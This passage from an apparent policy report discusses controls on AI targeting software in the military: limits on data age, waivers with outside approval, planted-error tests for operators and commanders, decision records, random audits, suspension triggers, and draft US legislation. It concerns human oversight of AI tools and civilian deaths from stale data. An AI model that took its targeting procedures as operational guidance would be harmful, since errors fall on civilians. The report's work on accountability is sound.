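However, the rule could require more checking than staff have time to do. Suppose 120 of the 300 entries are more than a year old and only three of them are wrong. Staff would have to recheck all 120 to find the three. At 15 minutes each, that takes 30 team-hours, and the four teams have a total of 24 team-hours before the strikes begin. The commander would have to drop or delay some targets, or find more staff. If she can waive the rule whenever it gets in the way, it will fail on the kind of day when Central Command's leaders reportedly bypassed their warnings. A waiver should therefore require approval from someone outside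 the operation and a written reason for each target.

A complete ban on AI in targeting might not have saved the warehouse, because analysts working by hand from the same database could have put it on the list, as they did with the school. But they would probably have produced a shorter list and had more time to examine each building.

On this evidence, a workable requirement would mainly limit how old the facts behind a target may be, show their dates on the screen, and cap how many recommendations the army accepts per hour. It would also include the tests of users, because people still have to carry out the rechecks and notice errors unrelated to age. Written reasons could be optional. However, this case favours rules about data because old data caused the error. If the program had instead mistaken a bus for a launcher in fresh images, the age limit would not have helped, and tested performance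 and the planted-error exercises would have mattered most.

### Who would run the checks, and with what records?

CSET assigns most of the work to the units that use the software. Operators would train and qualify, and each unit would be certified regularly. The officers who record flaws and mistakes would also advise colleagues and report incidents to a central repository. CSET wants the Pentagon to publish some of these reports so that other armed forces and civilian users can avoid the same mistakes.

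This plan has two gaps. First, the unit's own commander would award the qualifications, and a commander who needs the system urgently has a reason to pass everyone. Testers from outside the chain of command would have less reason to. Second, CSET's exams are for operators, so the commander who signs the list might never take one. She doesn't need to know how to operate the software, but she should at least be able to answer the ten questions about what it doesn't check.

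The exercises would take little of the teams' time. Ten teams that are always on duty work 87,600 team-hours a year, and if each took the 34-hour test twice a year, testing would use less than 1 percent of that. The army would also need people to write the exercises and keep the planted errors secret.

Records are a harder problem. The Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in American strikes that reportedly used AI and killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A military can't count a system's errors if it doesn't know when it used the system. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, but Just Security finds that the bills give little guidance on what those records should contain.

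A useful record would include the software version, the data it used and their dates, what the reviewer saw, how long she spent, and whether she accepted the recommendation. The software could save this automatically. People would have to find out what turned out to be true and add it, which takes much longer. If a headquarters investigated 20 of its 1,000 daily recommendations and each investigation took an hour, it would need about three full-time staff. The staff should choose the 20 at random from both accepted and rejected recommendations. Otherwise they would learn only about strikes that drew complaints, and nothing about good overrides.

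The requirement should also specify what the army must do if the results are poor. The ICRC wants armed forces to suspend a system when reviews reveal problems with its reliability, safety or legal compliance, and to resume using it only after modifying, retesting and reviewing it again. Suspending a system in the middle of a war would be a large step, so the army should decide beforehand which results would trigger it.

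American law may soon require some of this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that these systems have escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presumed that people remained in control. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The Senate's draft would require a repository of AI failures and training for personnel on how to question and override the software. In the summer of 2026 these were still separate drafts, which negotiators from the two chambers have to reconcile.

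Other countries have no forum devoted to these questions. Blanchard and Bruun say governments could add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process, or take no specific approach. They recommend that states consider whether they need a separate process, and that policymakers commission research on issues neglected in the weapons talks. Such a forum could start with the tests. A state could publish its pass marks and the share of its teams that met them without revealing code or data, although other governments would have to take its word for the results.
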